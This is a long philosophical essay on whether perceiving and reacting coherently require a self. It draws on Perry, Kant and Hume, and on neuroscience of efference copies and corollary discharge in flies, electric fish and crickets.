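# Whether perceiving and reacting to the world requires a self

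## The argument and what "self" can mean in it

Philosophers have long asked whether a creature needs a self to perceive the world and react to it, and psychologists, biologists and roboticists have since taken up the question. One long-standing answer is that it does, because a perception is of no use to a creature unless the creature takes it as bearing on itself. On this view, a thing with no sense of its own identity could not act coherently at all. Some people who hold the view use it to distinguish humans and other animals from computers, which they say only process information.

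A small case shows the appeal. Two people are standing beside a playing field when a ball comes fast towards one of them. Both see it, and both may judge its speed and path equally well. But only one of them has a reason to dodge, and she has it only if she takes the ball to be coming at *her*. Philosophers of action use a deadlier version, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*. François and Anais both believe that François is about to be shot, both want him not to be, and both believe that he will escape if he ducks. François ducks; Anais runs for help. Their beliefs and wishes about François are the same, so something else has to explain the difference, and a natural candidate is that François also believes that *he himself* is François. (Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who devised the François example, reject that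 explanation.)

No single author owns the argument that grows out of such cases. Put together from its various versions, it runs:

1. Perception can guide what a perceiver does only if the perceiver takes what it perceives in relation to itself.
2. To take something in relation to oneself, one needs a sense of one's own identity.
3. Computers have no sense of their own identity.
4. So computers cannot perceive the world, or react to it coherently, as animals do.

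A perceiver here is the whole system that takes in information through its senses and uses it, whether animal, human or machine. Excluding machines would settle the question by definition. A coherent reaction is behaviour that fits the perceiver's situation and goals and stays consistent over time, whether or not the perceiver intends it.

The premises, if true, show only that nothing a computer perceives can guide what it does. To conclude that computers cannot perceive, one must also assume that a perception has to be able to guide action. Some philosophers would readily accept this assumption. According to Noe (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, what we perceive depends on what we are ready to do, and a perceiver must implicitly understand how its own movements change what it senses, such as how an object looms larger as one walks up to it. Anyone who thinks that a creature unable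 to move could still see the ball will want an argument for the assumption.

"Identity" can mean being one and the same thing, or it can mean a social role, as Madden (2024) points out in *Personal Identity and the Self*. Psychologists often use the word for the attributes people find hardest to imagine themselves without, such as their gender or, for some, their profession. A person doesn't need a profession to dodge a ball, so the argument must be about sameness. It could still be about either the fact of sameness or the perceiver's grasp of that fact.

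### Being oneself and knowing it

The woman whose eyes detect the ball is the same woman whose legs move her out of its way, whether or not she ever thinks about this. *Perceptual Experience and Bodily Action* describes the relation between a person and her body as a set of ordinary facts: she perceives the world from that body's position, feels pain in that body and not in others, and can move it directly.

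The philosopher John Perry, who has written about self-knowledge since the 1970s, thinks that facts like these explain a great deal by themselves. In *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry 2023), he gives the example of two chickens. Each sees a kernel of corn in front of her, walks forward, pecks and gets fed. The two birds can be in the same inner state, yet each bird's state carries the information that there is corn in front of that particular bird, simply because of whose state it is and where she is standing. Neither needs an inner label for herself. Perry calls this kind of design efficient because evolution can put the same wiring into millions of animals, and each copy will serve the animal it sits in.

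Perry (2022) makes the same point about people in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* Someone in a bar who sees a waiter put down a full mug learns about the waiter and the mug, and also learns that there is a mug in front of him. According to Perry, this person needs no inner word for himself to learn this. His own position is built into how his seeing and reaching work, so he does not have to represent it. This can be called implicit self-relation.

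It works only as long as the fact of being one creature holds. Perry imagines a mad scientist in a cinema who crosses the stomach nerves of two viewers, so that one of them eats and the other feels full. The feeling would stop the wrong person from eating, and thinking "I am full" would not help that person, because the thought would be false. *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* (Smith 2024) reports a more extreme case from Gareth Evans. If someone's introspective knowledge came from one person and his bodily experience from another, his idea of "I" would pick out nobody, though from the inside he would seem to be thinking about himself. Thoughts about oneself depend on the fact of being one creature and cannot replace it.

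Sometimes, though, the fact holds but doesn't help the perceiver. The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach once got on a bus, saw a scruffy, bookish man at the far end and thought, "That man is a shabby pedagogue." He was looking into a mirror. Perry (1998), in *The Self*, extends the story by considering how Mach would have checked a vest for lint. While the confusion lasted, Mach would have had to walk down the bus to check that man's vest, but he could have checked his own by looking down. And if he had seen lint in the mirror, he would have had no reason to brush his own vest until he realised that he was the man he saw.

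Mach and the chickens differ in how they get their information. A kernel of corn that looks straight ahead is normally straight ahead of the animal that sees it. But a figure in a mirror or a name on a list could be anybody, so to act on such information, a perceiver must somehow represent that it is the one concerned. Perry's cases, which are anecdotes and inventions, show that a perceiver can be the one concerned without grasping that it is. Biologists would have to find out whether a real hen relies on the fact or on a grasp of it.

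### Five meanings, from weak to strong

Madden calls the use of the noun "self" anarchic. Writers on the mind speak of a bodily self, a narrative self and a minimal self, distinguished by how people represent or experience themselves. Five meanings matter for the argument.

The weakest sense of "self" involves only self-relative information, which is information about how things are related to the perceiver, such as "two metres ahead". A newborn that sees a nipple in front of it and starts to suck uses such information. Perry speaks of agent-relative knowledge, and in *Myself and "I"* (1998) he holds that a creature can have it without any idea of itself.

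Self-representation requires more, namely an internal state that stands for the perceiver and that the system can use. The moving dot on a phone's map is a simple example, since it stands for the phone and the route-finding software uses it. Some animals seem to have something comparable. On Perry's account, a chimpanzee that sees a red mark on the face in the mirror and then rubs its own face has combined what it learned from the mirror with what it knows about itself in the usual ways. A self-model is a self-representation detailed enough to predict and plan with, for instance one that covers the body's shape and how it moves.

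First-person thought, which philosophers call *de se*, is thought about oneself *as* oneself, the kind a person naturally expresses with "I". Mach had such a thought when he thought "I am a shabby pedagogue". Bermúdez (2024), in *Self-Consciousness*, uses the stock example of Oedipus to distinguish it from thought that merely happens to be about oneself. Oedipus knew for a long time that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate. He was the slayer, so in a sense he knew something about himself, but his behaviour changed only when he learned that he himself would meet that fate.

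A sense of self is the felt awareness of being a subject, of owning a body or of being the source of one's actions. The rubber-hand illusion disturbs this sense. An experimenter brushes a rubber hand that the volunteer can see while also brushing the volunteer's own hand, which is hidden. Volunteers reliably report feeling the touch of the brush they see, but it is less clear what exactly has changed in them. Bermúdez doubts that a special feeling of "mineness" lies behind the judgement that a hand is one's own. A bare sensation could not carry the information that the hand is mine, and a feeling that did carry it would be hard to distinguish from the judgement it should explain.

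The last meaning of "self" is a sense of identity over time, which means taking oneself to be the same individual in the past, present and future. John Locke built this into his definition of a person as a being that can consider itself "the same thinking thing in different times and places". Without it, threats and promises about next year would not influence anyone. Perry suggests that it may even be involved in eating cake, since I would have no reason to put the cake in my own mouth rather than someone else's unless I thought that I would be the one to taste it. His example of chickens, twenty-five years later, suggests a simpler explanation, because a chicken can get corn into its own mouth with its neck and beak without thinking about who will enjoy it.

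Perry has a better case for testing this last meaning. Elwood, a soldier, loses his memory in battle and wakes up in a hospital where nobody can identify him. Shown a list of the missing, he cannot say which of them he is. Yet when the nurse brings a tray, he says that he is hungry, and he knows that the food has to go into his own mouth. Elwood still has some sense of identity over time, because he remembers what has happened since he wandered off, but he can eat normally without remembering most of his past.

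It is an open question whether each of these meanings presupposes the weaker ones. Bermúdez thinks that self-consciousness comes in degrees and is far more widespread than philosophers used to assume, which fits the idea that they do. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who start from the description of experience, would order the meanings differently, with a thin sense of self first and representing oneself or saying "I" later.

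### What a self might be for

The argument's conclusion treats perceiving and reacting together, but a self might be necessary for one and not the other. Seeing the ball is perception, flinching out of its way is a coherent reaction, and stepping aside to save one's glasses is an intentional action, done on purpose and for a reason. In *Why Computers Can't Act*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981) argued that computers can't act intentionally because they lack the first-person perspective that intentions require. One could accept her argument and still hold that a computer can detect a ball and get out of its way.

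Other claims in the family are about perception itself. Aristotle held that a person who perceives anything must at the same time perceive his own existence. Locke thought that we are conscious of our own being in every act of sensation. Immanuel Kant held that an "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) traces this history and contrasts these views with David Hume's. When Hume looked inward, he found heat or cold, light or shade, pain or pleasure, but never observed a self.

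All these authors were writing about creatures that are aware of what they perceive, but a great deal of seeing happens without awareness. McDermott observes in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness* that people are conscious of looking for their glasses but not of what their brains do to process the visual information. Someone who ducks before she knows what flew past has used information from her eyes without yet consciously perceiving a ball. So "perceive" in the argument can mean either conscious perception or only that a system picks up information through its senses and uses it.

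The choice matters because some of the strongest claims about the self apply only to conscious perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Consciousness and Intentionality*, the phenomenologist Dan Zahavi holds that a basic "for-me-ness" is essential to consciousness, meaning that an experience is always an experience *for* someone. The encyclopedia's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* describes this sort of self-consciousness as "prereflective". It is present whenever one consciously perceives anything, and it differs from recognising oneself in a mirror or using the word "I". Not everybody finds it when they look. Madden, laying out the sceptic's side, closes his eyes and notices a hum of bodily sensation, a distant engine and a stale taste of coffee, but no owner of these experiences.

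If Zahavi is right, every conscious perceiver has a very thin kind of self, and to ask whether a computer has one is to ask whether it is conscious. That question is hard, but it is separate from whether a computer can use what its sensors pick up. For-me-ness is a feature of experience, and nobody in this dispute has yet given a reason to think that steering round an obstacle depends on it.

### How the argument can slide

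The first premise is that perception guides action only if the perceiver takes things in relation to itself. A car that uses radar and a computer to brake for obstacles meets this condition. When a ball rolls into the road, the information that there is a ball somewhere is useless for braking. The car has to detect that the ball is twelve metres ahead and getting closer. The premise is convincing because it requires only this kind of self-relative information.

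The second premise is that taking things in relation to oneself requires a sense of identity. This too sounds right if one pictures a driver thinking "that is coming at me", since someone who thinks this presumably has some notion of who "me" is. But this changes the subject to first-person thought. The third premise is that computers have no sense of identity, and here the phrase means something more demanding, something like Locke's definition. The premise sounds right in that sense, since the car's computer surely does not regard itself as the same individual that left the garage this morning. The conclusion is that the car cannot react to the ball.

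But it brakes.

Keeping one meaning fixed stops the argument from sliding between meanings, but makes its premises harder to accept together. If "a sense of identity" means only having self-relative information, the first two premises are safe and the third is false, because the car's computer works with distances from the car. If it means a sense of identity over time, the third premise is plausible for this car, but the first two together make the very strong claim that no creature can use its perceptions unless it takes itself to be the same individual from one day to the next. Elwood's supper is evidence against the stronger versions of this claim, and the chickens, if Perry describes them correctly, are evidence against all versions. Self-representation falls somewhere between these two meanings. An engineer could give the car a model of its own width and turning circle or leave it out,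 so the truth of the third premise would vary from one computer to another.

None of this refutes the argument, which can be repaired in several ways. A defender could say that braking once is a poor example of coherent reaction. The behaviour that counts stays consistent over months, and a creature that carries out a plan may well have to see itself as the one that made it. Another defender could keep the weak meaning of "self" and deny that the car has even that. On this view, "twelve metres" is a number in a memory chip that doesn't mean "ahead of *me*" to anyone, because nothing that happens to the car matters to it. A third could give up on coherent reaction and claim only that computers have no conscious perceptions, or cannot do things on purpose, which might be true even of a machine that dodges every ball.

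## Kant on perceptions belonging to one subject

The Scottish philosopher David Hume reported in 1739 that he could observe no self. He was answering philosophers who held that everyone is conscious of a self at every moment, and that violent passion only makes people more aware of it. In *Of personal identity*, Hume asked where the idea of such a self could come from. He held that every real idea derives from an impression, which is something a person has felt or sensed. The idea of a self that lasts a lifetime would have to come from an impression that lasts as long, and Hume knew of none, since pain and pleasure, grief and joy keep replacing one another. He concluded that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions", though he granted, with some irony, that someone else might perceive something simple and lasting in himself.

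Hume's failure to find an owner of his perceptions does not prove that they have none. Madden notes that this conclusion would follow if conscious experiences had no hidden nature, so that reflecting on them would reveal anything they depend on. Anyone who rejects this assumption can say that Hume's perceptions belong to a brain or a whole organism, which he could hardly have discovered by introspection. But Hume could presumably still find his way around, so if he described himself accurately, a person can use his perceptions perfectly well without also perceiving a self that has them.

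In *The Possibility of Combination in General* and the sections that follow it in the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), Kant agrees with Hume that the awareness accompanying one perception after another is scattered and does not reveal a single subject. He adds that the bare "I" gives us nothing to observe. He asks what must be true of several perceptions for anyone to know an object through them.

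### The steps of the argument

Put in plain terms, Kant's answer runs:

1. To experience an object is to take many perceptions as perceptions of one thing.
2. The senses supply the perceptions but not their combination, so the perceiver has to combine them.
3. A perceiver can combine perceptions only if they all belong to one consciousness.
4. Perceptions belong to one consciousness only if the perceiver can think of each of them as its own.
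5. So a perceiver that experiences objects must be able to think of its perceptions as its own.

In *Animals and Objectivity*, McLear quotes an unpublished note in which Kant uses the example of a plate that is round, warm and made of tin. The object is the plate, not its roundness or its warmth, and to experience it is to take these properties as belonging together in it. We see the round shape and feel the warmth, but neither sight nor touch supplies the connection between them. Kant says that the understanding, the faculty of thought, makes this connection and can do so without our being conscious of it. He thinks we need to make such connections to know even a line. To know a line, he says, I must draw it, which presumably means that I must retain the earlier parts while I add the later ones.

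In the third step, the perceptions come together in one consciousness, which is necessary for anyone to be aware of a plate that is both round and warm. Suppose one diner looks at the plate without touching it, and another, blindfolded, touches only its middle. Between them they have all the perceptions, but neither is aware that the plate is both round and warm.

The fourth step contains Kant's most famous sentence on the subject: "It must be possible for the 'I think' to accompany all my representations". "Representation" is his general word for perceptions, sensations, thoughts and the like. Otherwise, he argues, something would be represented in me that I could not think, and such a representation would be impossible, "or at least would be nothing to me".

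Kant says only that it "must be possible" for someone to think of her perceptions as hers. When she looks at a plate, she doesn't also have to think "I see a round thing, I feel a warm thing". He says her perceptions are hers even if she is not conscious of them as hers. A few lines later he seems to require more, because he writes that the identity of consciousness is possible only through consciousness of combining representations. But he then explains that to call representations mine is to think that I unite them, or at least that I can. The reading that requires only this ability also fits better with his remark that we may combine things without being conscious of it.

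Of the five meanings of "self", Kant's argument concerns first-person thought, and it requires only a capacity for it. Such a thought can contain very little about the thinker. Elwood, the soldier who could not say which name on the list was his, can still think "I see a tray". The steps above require one subject throughout the perceptions being combined, which for a short line may be a second or two. They don't require the subject to have a view about next year. Kant himself, however, writes of a single self-consciousness for all of a person's representations.

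Scholars disagree about whether Kant's reasoning works. Westphal, in *Kant's Transcendental Deduction of the Categories*, defends the larger argument containing these steps as valid and sound, but McLear notes that several commentators dispute the validity of the passage linking the unity of consciousness to objects.

### What it leaves open about sensing

Even if every step of Kant's argument is right, its conclusion is about experiencing objects, and Kant meant something demanding by this. A person holding a stone might say "I feel an impression of weight", which reports a feeling that accompanies the holding. Or they might say "It, the body, is heavy", which is meant to be true of the stone whatever state the speaker is in. Only the second is a judgement about an object, and having often felt weight while holding a stone does not amount to making that judgement.

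The first kind of connection is association, which Kant regards as a matter of circumstance. The same word may remind two people of different things. Association can still be useful. A creature that has often felt weight after seeing a stone could come to expect the weight when it sees the next one, and brace its legs. Kant's argument does not rule this out. He denies only that the creature would thereby have judged that the stone is heavy.

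Kant says that the senses must supply their material before the understanding works on it and independently of that work, but he leaves open how they do so. He also says that a representation its owner could never think about would be impossible, "or at least" nothing to the owner. If the second description is right, such a state could occur and have effects in a creature, although the creature could never think about it.

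### The letter to Marcus Herz

Kant took up this possibility two years later, in a letter to his former student Marcus Herz dated 26 May 1789. Herz had asked him to look at a long manuscript by the philosopher Salomon Maimon, and Kant replied after reading two sections. Stepanenko (2023), in *Correspondencia entre Kant, Maimon y Herz*, translates the exchange into Spanish and notes that Kant rarely wrote about animal cognition himself; most of what survives comes from students' lecture notes.

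In the letter, Kant first repeats the doctrine of the *Critique*. Without the conditions he has described, the data of his senses would never represent objects. He could not even know that he had them, and for him as a knower they would be nothing. He then imagines being an animal. The same data could still be linked in him by laws of association and influence his feelings and desires, but he would know nothing through them, not even his own state, and he would not be conscious of his own existence. He adds that this would hold even if he were conscious of each representation singly, but not of how they are united in the representation of an object.

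Translators differ over what Kant says the animal is unaware of. In the English version quoted in *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals*, the representations influence feeling and desire "without my being aware of them", so the animal is unaware of its representations. In Stepanenko's Spanish translation, it is unaware of its own existence. The Spanish makes better sense of what follows, since Kant next supposes that the animal is conscious of each representation. It also fits a late note, quoted in the same English paper, in which Kant describes an animal as having something before its senses without knowing that it exists.

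Suppose an ox has often eaten hay in its stall. When it sees the stall door, the sight calls up a representation of hay by association, this arouses a desire, and the ox walks in. Kant allows each of these links, and none of them includes an "I". In an essay of 1762, which McLear quotes, he had already distinguished between judging that one thing differs from another and being driven to different actions by different representations. He held that a dog can do only the second. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, published the year after the letter, he still says that animals act in accordance with representations, and he rejects Descartes's view that they are machines.

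Kant's letter to Herz makes him a poor authority for the claim that a creature without a sense of its own identity could not react coherently to what it perceives. I would not use the letter to support more than that. It is a thought experiment in private correspondence, which Kant told Herz was not for publication, and an "orderly" play of representations is much less than a plan that stays coherent for months. Kant doesn't say how much an animal could do by association, but he plainly thought it could do something.

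Scholars disagree about how much Kant's animals are aware of. McLear holds, in *Kant on Animal Consciousness*, that they can consciously perceive objects around them but cannot ascribe that perceiving to themselves. Browning describes a similar reading, on which animals are clearly and distinctly conscious of particular things but lack reflection, concepts and judgement. Leland argues in *Kant on Consciousness in Animals* that the texts, especially the early ones, deny them conscious representations altogether. Stepanenko takes the letter to show that animal representations are not about anything, and are only sensations that prompt action according to natural laws. These readings differ over whether a dog perceives a bone *as an object* and whether it does so consciously, but we can accept that the dog gets to the bone without settling either question.

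It is also hard to use Kant to support a division between living creatures and computers. *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals* quotes his statement that having the "I" in his representations raises the human being infinitely above all other living beings on earth, which would put the ox on the same side as computers. Kant does separate animals from machines, but he does so because an organised being has a power to form and propagate itself, which a mere machine lacks. Someone could build an argument about computers on that difference, but it would not be about self-consciousness.

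### Does the unity have to be represented?

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Suppose an owl hears a rustle on its left, sees something move on its left, and turns its head to the spot that fits both signals. For this to work, the signals must come together in the same owl at roughly the same time. It is much less obvious that the owl must also be able to register both as its own. If the rustle had come from another owl's ears, the turn would go wrong, and labelling the signal "mine" would not correct it, just as it would not help Perry's cinema-goers with their crossed nerves.

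One can therefore accept that perceptions must be united but deny that anything must represent their unity. Hume offers a model later in the same text, where he calls the mind a system of perceptions that are linked by cause and effect and that produce, destroy, influence and modify one another. He compares it to a republic, which can change its members and even its constitution while the ties between its citizens keep it going. Those ties could hold the republic together even if no citizen ever thought about it as a whole. Hume himself considered the identity we ascribe to a mind a fiction, but the objection needs only his causal links, which are enough to make many states work as one system whether or not the system represents its own unity.

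Kant's use of "my" makes it easy to miss the difference between a perception occurring in me and my being able to call it mine. He says that his principle is analytic, or true by virtue of its meaning, because it requires only that *my* representations meet the condition under which I can ascribe them to myself. If "mine" means that I can call the perception mine, the principle is true but trivial, and one can ask why perceptions have to be mine in that sense before they can be combined. If "mine" means only that a perception occurs in me and interacts with the others there, combination plausibly requires it, but the ability to say "I think" does not follow.

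A defender of Kant could define objective experience so that it requires the ability to think about one's own perceptions. McLear separates several meanings of "objective". In a weak one, a representation is objective if it can be accurate or inaccurate. In the most demanding one, which he calls reflective objectivity, the representation must meet some condition that the perceiver can state and know to be met. McLear cites P. F. Strawson's *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), a study of Kant's *Critique*, for a position along these lines. If experience of objects has to be objective in this way, a perceiver of objects must be able to think about its own perceptions, and something like Kant's conclusion follows. But this standard is so high that if a creature fails it, we still know little about whether the creature can see where it is going.

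McLear finds no reason in Kant to make the weaker kinds of objectivity depend on the reflective kind. One of his examples is the chicken sexer, who is aware of something about the chicks that lets her reliably sort males from females, though she cannot fully say what it is. An animal looking at a red ball might likewise be aware of a continuous round patch of red at a particular place, without thinking of the ball as a thing that *has* a colour and a shape. McLear points out that Kant does not count association as one of the mind's acts of synthesis, although it seems able to produce complex states. If so, association combines some perceptions without the self-consciousness that synthesis requires.

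I think the best Kantian reply returns to the example of the stone, which feels heavier at the end of a long day. A creature that has only associations will feel more weight and perhaps put the stone down sooner, but a person can say that the stone is no heavier and that she is tired. To say this, she has to separate how the stone feels to her from how it is, which requires being able to think of the feeling as hers. On this view, a creature may be able to combine signals without being able to represent their unity, but it cannot judge without that ability, because judging requires being able to treat a perception as possibly one's own mistake.

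This seems right to me about people who make such judgements, but it is less clear that separating one's own state from the state of the world always works this way. A kitchen scale can reset its zero, and so keep its own drift out of the weight of the flour, without thinking about itself. The Kantian will answer that the scale judges nothing and only displays a more accurate number. I agree, but that answer applies only to judging, not to reacting. It may help someone like Baker, whose claim is about acting intentionally, if acting for a reason involves judgements of this sort. To extend it to coherent reaction, one would have to show that a creature cannot dodge a ball without first judging that there is a ball, but Kant's own dog manages without judging anything.

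## How nervous systems separate self-caused from outside change

A person who says that the stone is no heavier and that she is tired has separated a change in herself from a change in the world. Animals that make no judgments face a simpler version of this task, because their own movements change what they sense. Hershberger (2023) takes an example from the philosopher John Dewey: when someone looks at a candle flame, any eye movement also shifts the flame's image. The flame still seems to stay in place, but if the person closes one eye and gently presses on the lid of the other, things appear to move. Stan Franklin, in *Why subjective consciousness?*, uses this experiment to introduce a problem he considers crucial for every animal that moves, and perhaps for robots too: how to distinguish real movement in the surroundings from apparent movement that the animal itself has produced.

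Biologists call the sensory input that an animal's own movement causes *reafference*, and input from outside events *exafference*. Receptors in the eye or the skin cannot distinguish the two (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020, *A History of Corollary Discharge*), so the nervous system usually has to separate them further inside. Even an earthworm recoils from a touch but not from the ground that rubs against its skin as it crawls. *Phase-Specific Motor Efference during a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (Alonso, Sanchez Merlinsky and Szczupak, 2020) reports that a leech's neurons for light touch also respond when its own muscles raise the rings of its skin.

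### A copy of the command

*Das Reafferenzprinzip* (von Holst and Mittelstaedt, 1950) proposed that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system. The copy predicts how the movement will change the sensory input. The sensory system subtracts this prediction from the actual input, and whatever remains must have come from outside.

They called the copy an "efference copy". In the same year, the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry independently proposed a "corollary discharge", an internal signal that follows directly from a motor command. Many biologists use the terms interchangeably, but Fukutomi and Carlson reserve "efference copy" for signals that cancel a predicted input. A corollary discharge can also block or strengthen the input.

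Suppose an animal turns its eye to the right at 10 degrees a second in a still room. If rightward motion is positive, the image slips across the eye at −10. The nervous system uses a copy of the command that moved the eye to predict a slip of −10. Subtracting the prediction from the actual slip leaves 0, so the animal takes the room to be still. If the room were turning right at 3 degrees a second, the slip would be −7, and subtracting the prediction would leave +3, the room's own motion. When a finger pushes the eye, there is no command to copy, so nothing cancels the slip and the room seems to move.

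Many animals have a reflex that turns them with moving surroundings, which keeps the image steady. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt studied this reflex by placing the hoverfly *Eristalis* inside a cylinder with vertical black and white stripes. The fly closely followed the cylinder's rotation, but it turned freely when the cylinder was still. This free turning is puzzling because a fly that turns right sees the stripes move left, so the reflex should turn it back.

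The fly still responds to what it sees while it is turning. The two researchers showed this by rotating its head 180 degrees about the long axis of its body, which swapped leftward and rightward motion, and fixing it there with wax. Once the fly started to turn in either direction, it circled continuously. In darkness, however, it moved more or less normally, according to Vallortigara (2021) in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*.

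The subtraction explains the circling. When the fly with the rotated head turns right at 10 degrees a second, the slip is +10, but the prediction is still −10. The remainder is +20, as if the surroundings were moving right at twice the speed of the turn. The reflex turns the fly further right to keep up, which makes the slip larger, and so on.

A swellfish circled in a similar way after Sperry rotated one of its eyes by 180 degrees and covered the other with foil. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the brain that received signals from the rotated eye, but not when he removed various other parts.

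### Why the circling does not settle the matter

These experiments became the classic evidence for an efference copy, but a fly without an efference copy would also circle. The table shows the four cases for a fly that turns right at 10 degrees per second in a still cylinder.

| Head | Copy of the command? | Slip | Prediction | Remainder | Effect of the reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | −10 | −10 | 0 | None |
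| Normal | No | −10 | None | −10 | Opposes the turn |
| Rotated | Yes | +10 | −10 | +20 | Adds to the turn |
| Rotated | No | +10 | None | +10 | Adds to the turn |

With a rotated head, the reflex adds to the turn whether or not there is a copy, so the result does not decide between the two explanations. Sperry's surgery does not either, because removing the place where the eye's signals arrive would stop the circling in both cases.

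The remaining case is the normal fly without a copy, whose reflex opposes every turn. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979) report in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* that Mittelstaedt himself saw in 1951 that such a fly could still turn. The fly only has to add its turning command to the reflex. Let *c* be the speed at which the command alone would turn the fly, and let *g* be the strength of the reflex, so that a slip of one degree a second adds *g* degrees a second of turning in the same direction. A fly turning at speed *v* in a still cylinder sees a slip of −*v*. Its speed is therefore *v* = *c* − *gv*, which gives *v* = *c*/(1 + *g*).

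If *g* is 9, the fly follows a rotating cylinder at nine tenths of its speed. In a still cylinder, a command for 10 degrees a second produces a turn of only 1, and a command for 100 produces a turn of 10. The fly can therefore overcome its reflex with a larger command, without separating self-caused slip from any other kind. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt thought that the reflex would hold the fly in place without a copy of the command. When the head is rotated, the equation becomes *v* = *c* + *gv*, and for any *g* above 1 the fly turns faster and faster until its muscles reach their limit.

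Houseflies may steer in roughly this way. Experiments in the 1970s found no sign that the flies treat self-caused and outside motion differently, as Heisenberg and Wolf (1988) note in *Reafferent control of optomotor yaw torque in Drosophila melanogaster*.

### Animals that do predict

Fruit flies respond differently to motion they cause and motion they don't. Heisenberg and Wolf glued a fly to an instrument that measured how hard it was trying to turn, and a motor rotated the surrounding pattern to match, so the fly seemed to be steering. Occasionally the fly made a brief, strong effort to turn. During these efforts, it did not respond to the motion that such a turn would cause, but when the experimenters moved the pattern in the opposite direction, it quickly and vigorously tried to turn in response. A fly that was blind during its turns would have responded to neither motion, and one that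 just added turning commands to its reflex to visual motion should have resisted the motion its own turn would cause.

In their later experiments, Heisenberg and Wolf let flies control the pattern while a slow, artificial rotation pushed it off course. They recorded the pattern's motion and then replayed it to the same flies, which could no longer control it. Averaged across ten flies, the steering response was 50 or 65 percent smaller during the replay, depending on the pattern. It should have been the same both times if steering depended only on what the flies saw. The flies needed less than a tenth of a second to distinguish the two kinds of motion. A shift of 0.1 degrees against the expected direction was enough to set off a fast response, while shifts in the expected direction had no comparable effect.

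Later recordings have found signals of this kind in the fly's brain. *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system* (Kim, Fenk and colleagues, 2016) reports that nine visual neurons that drive the reflex receive inputs related to the fly's own movements. The same laboratory had already shown that such inputs silence one of these neurons during rapid turns.

The clearest case of subtraction comes from African mormyrid fish, which send out brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail. They also detect the much weaker electric fields of worms and insects. The receptors for these weak fields respond to the fish's own pulse for about 100 milliseconds, and a fish that ignored its receptors for that long after every pulse could miss its prey. Fukutomi and Carlson describe an experiment in which Curtis Bell used a drug to silence a fish's electric organ while its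 brain kept issuing pulse commands. His equipment delivered an artificial pulse after each command. At first, neurons in the brain region that receives the electric signals responded strongly to the artificial pulses. After several minutes of pairing, they responded much less.

Bell then switched off the artificial pulse. The neurons, which had not responded to the command alone before the pairing, now responded to it with roughly the inverse of their original response to the pulse. The brain had learned a "negative image" of what usually followed the command and was adding it to the input, which cancels the pulse but leaves a nearby worm detectable. With no pulse to cancel, the negative image appeared alone and gradually faded.

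### One neuron in a singing cricket

A corollary discharge doesn't always contain such a detailed prediction. A male cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together, and the song is louder than 100 decibels at the source. Its ears are on its front legs, so they are exposed to the full noise. Without protection, its hearing would become less sensitive, and the cricket could miss sounds from elsewhere.

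James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig found out how crickets deal with the sound of their own song in experiments that ended in 2006 (also reviewed by Fukutomi and Carlson). Crickets rarely sing with electrodes in them, so the researchers triggered the song by injecting chemicals into the brain. They tracked the wings optically 5,000 times a second and recorded from neurons that receive signals from the ears. These neurons fired in response to the cricket's own song, but something damped their response, so they fired at a lower rate than they did to 100-decibel sounds when the cricket was resting.

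To find out whether the noise caused the damping, Poulet and Hedwig removed one forewing, so that the cricket made its singing movements silently. Inhibitory signals still reached the hearing neurons in time with the wing. The cricket might have been feeling its wing move, so they next cut the motor and sensory nerves, leaving only the nerves from the ears. The cricket could then neither move nor feel movement, but its brain still produced the rhythm of the song and the inhibition kept time with it, so the inhibition had to come from the motor system.

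Researchers traced the damping of a cricket's hearing neurons during singing to a single identified neuron in the part of the nerve cord that controls the wings. This neuron plays no part in producing the song. When they activated it, the hearing neurons became less responsive, and when they inactivated it during singing, the damping disappeared. Fukutomi and Carlson conclude that the neuron appears necessary and sufficient for the damping.

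The singing neuron has branches in every part of the cricket's central nervous system, but it does not damp every sense that needs damping during the song. Hairs at the cricket's rear detect the air current of an approaching predator, and *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* reports that the singing neuron has no effect on the neurons serving these hairs. The singing neuron fires as the wings close and make the sound, but the wind-sensitive neurons are already inhibited while the wings are opening, so a separate pathway must inhibit them. The cricket therefore has at least two circuits that each cancel one side effect of singing, and nothing in these results suggests that either one informs the animal as a whole that it is the singer.

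### Evolutionary claims about consciousness and the self

In *The liabilities of mobility* (2005), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker links the problem of self-caused change to the origin of consciousness. An earthworm can solve it with large nerve fibres along its body, but the problem is much harder for an animal with several sense organs on a jointed, swivelling body. Merker observes that we are conscious of a stable world in which to act, but not of the many corrections that make it appear stable. He suggests that consciousness evolved to help mobile animals with centralised brains decide what to do.

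Merker's proposal is about what consciousness is for. If it is right, subtracting self-caused motion may help to produce a conscious world, but an animal is not conscious of doing the subtraction. The earthworm also shows that some versions of the problem can be solved without a central brain. Vallortigara raises the more basic difficulty that none of these accounts explains how a copied command could give rise to a feeling.

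Vallortigara's own answer starts from touch. If you move your finger against a small object, you mostly notice the object, but if someone pushes the object against your resting finger, you feel something happening *to you*. He suggests that every touch prompts a bodily reaction, and that the brain receives a copy of this reaction. When you move your finger, the copy of that movement cancels the copy of the reaction, so you perceive only the object. When you are passive, nothing cancels the copy of the reaction, and you feel the touch. The idea is ingenious, but he supports it with everyday experience and a diagram, not with an experiment that could distinguish it from rival accounts.

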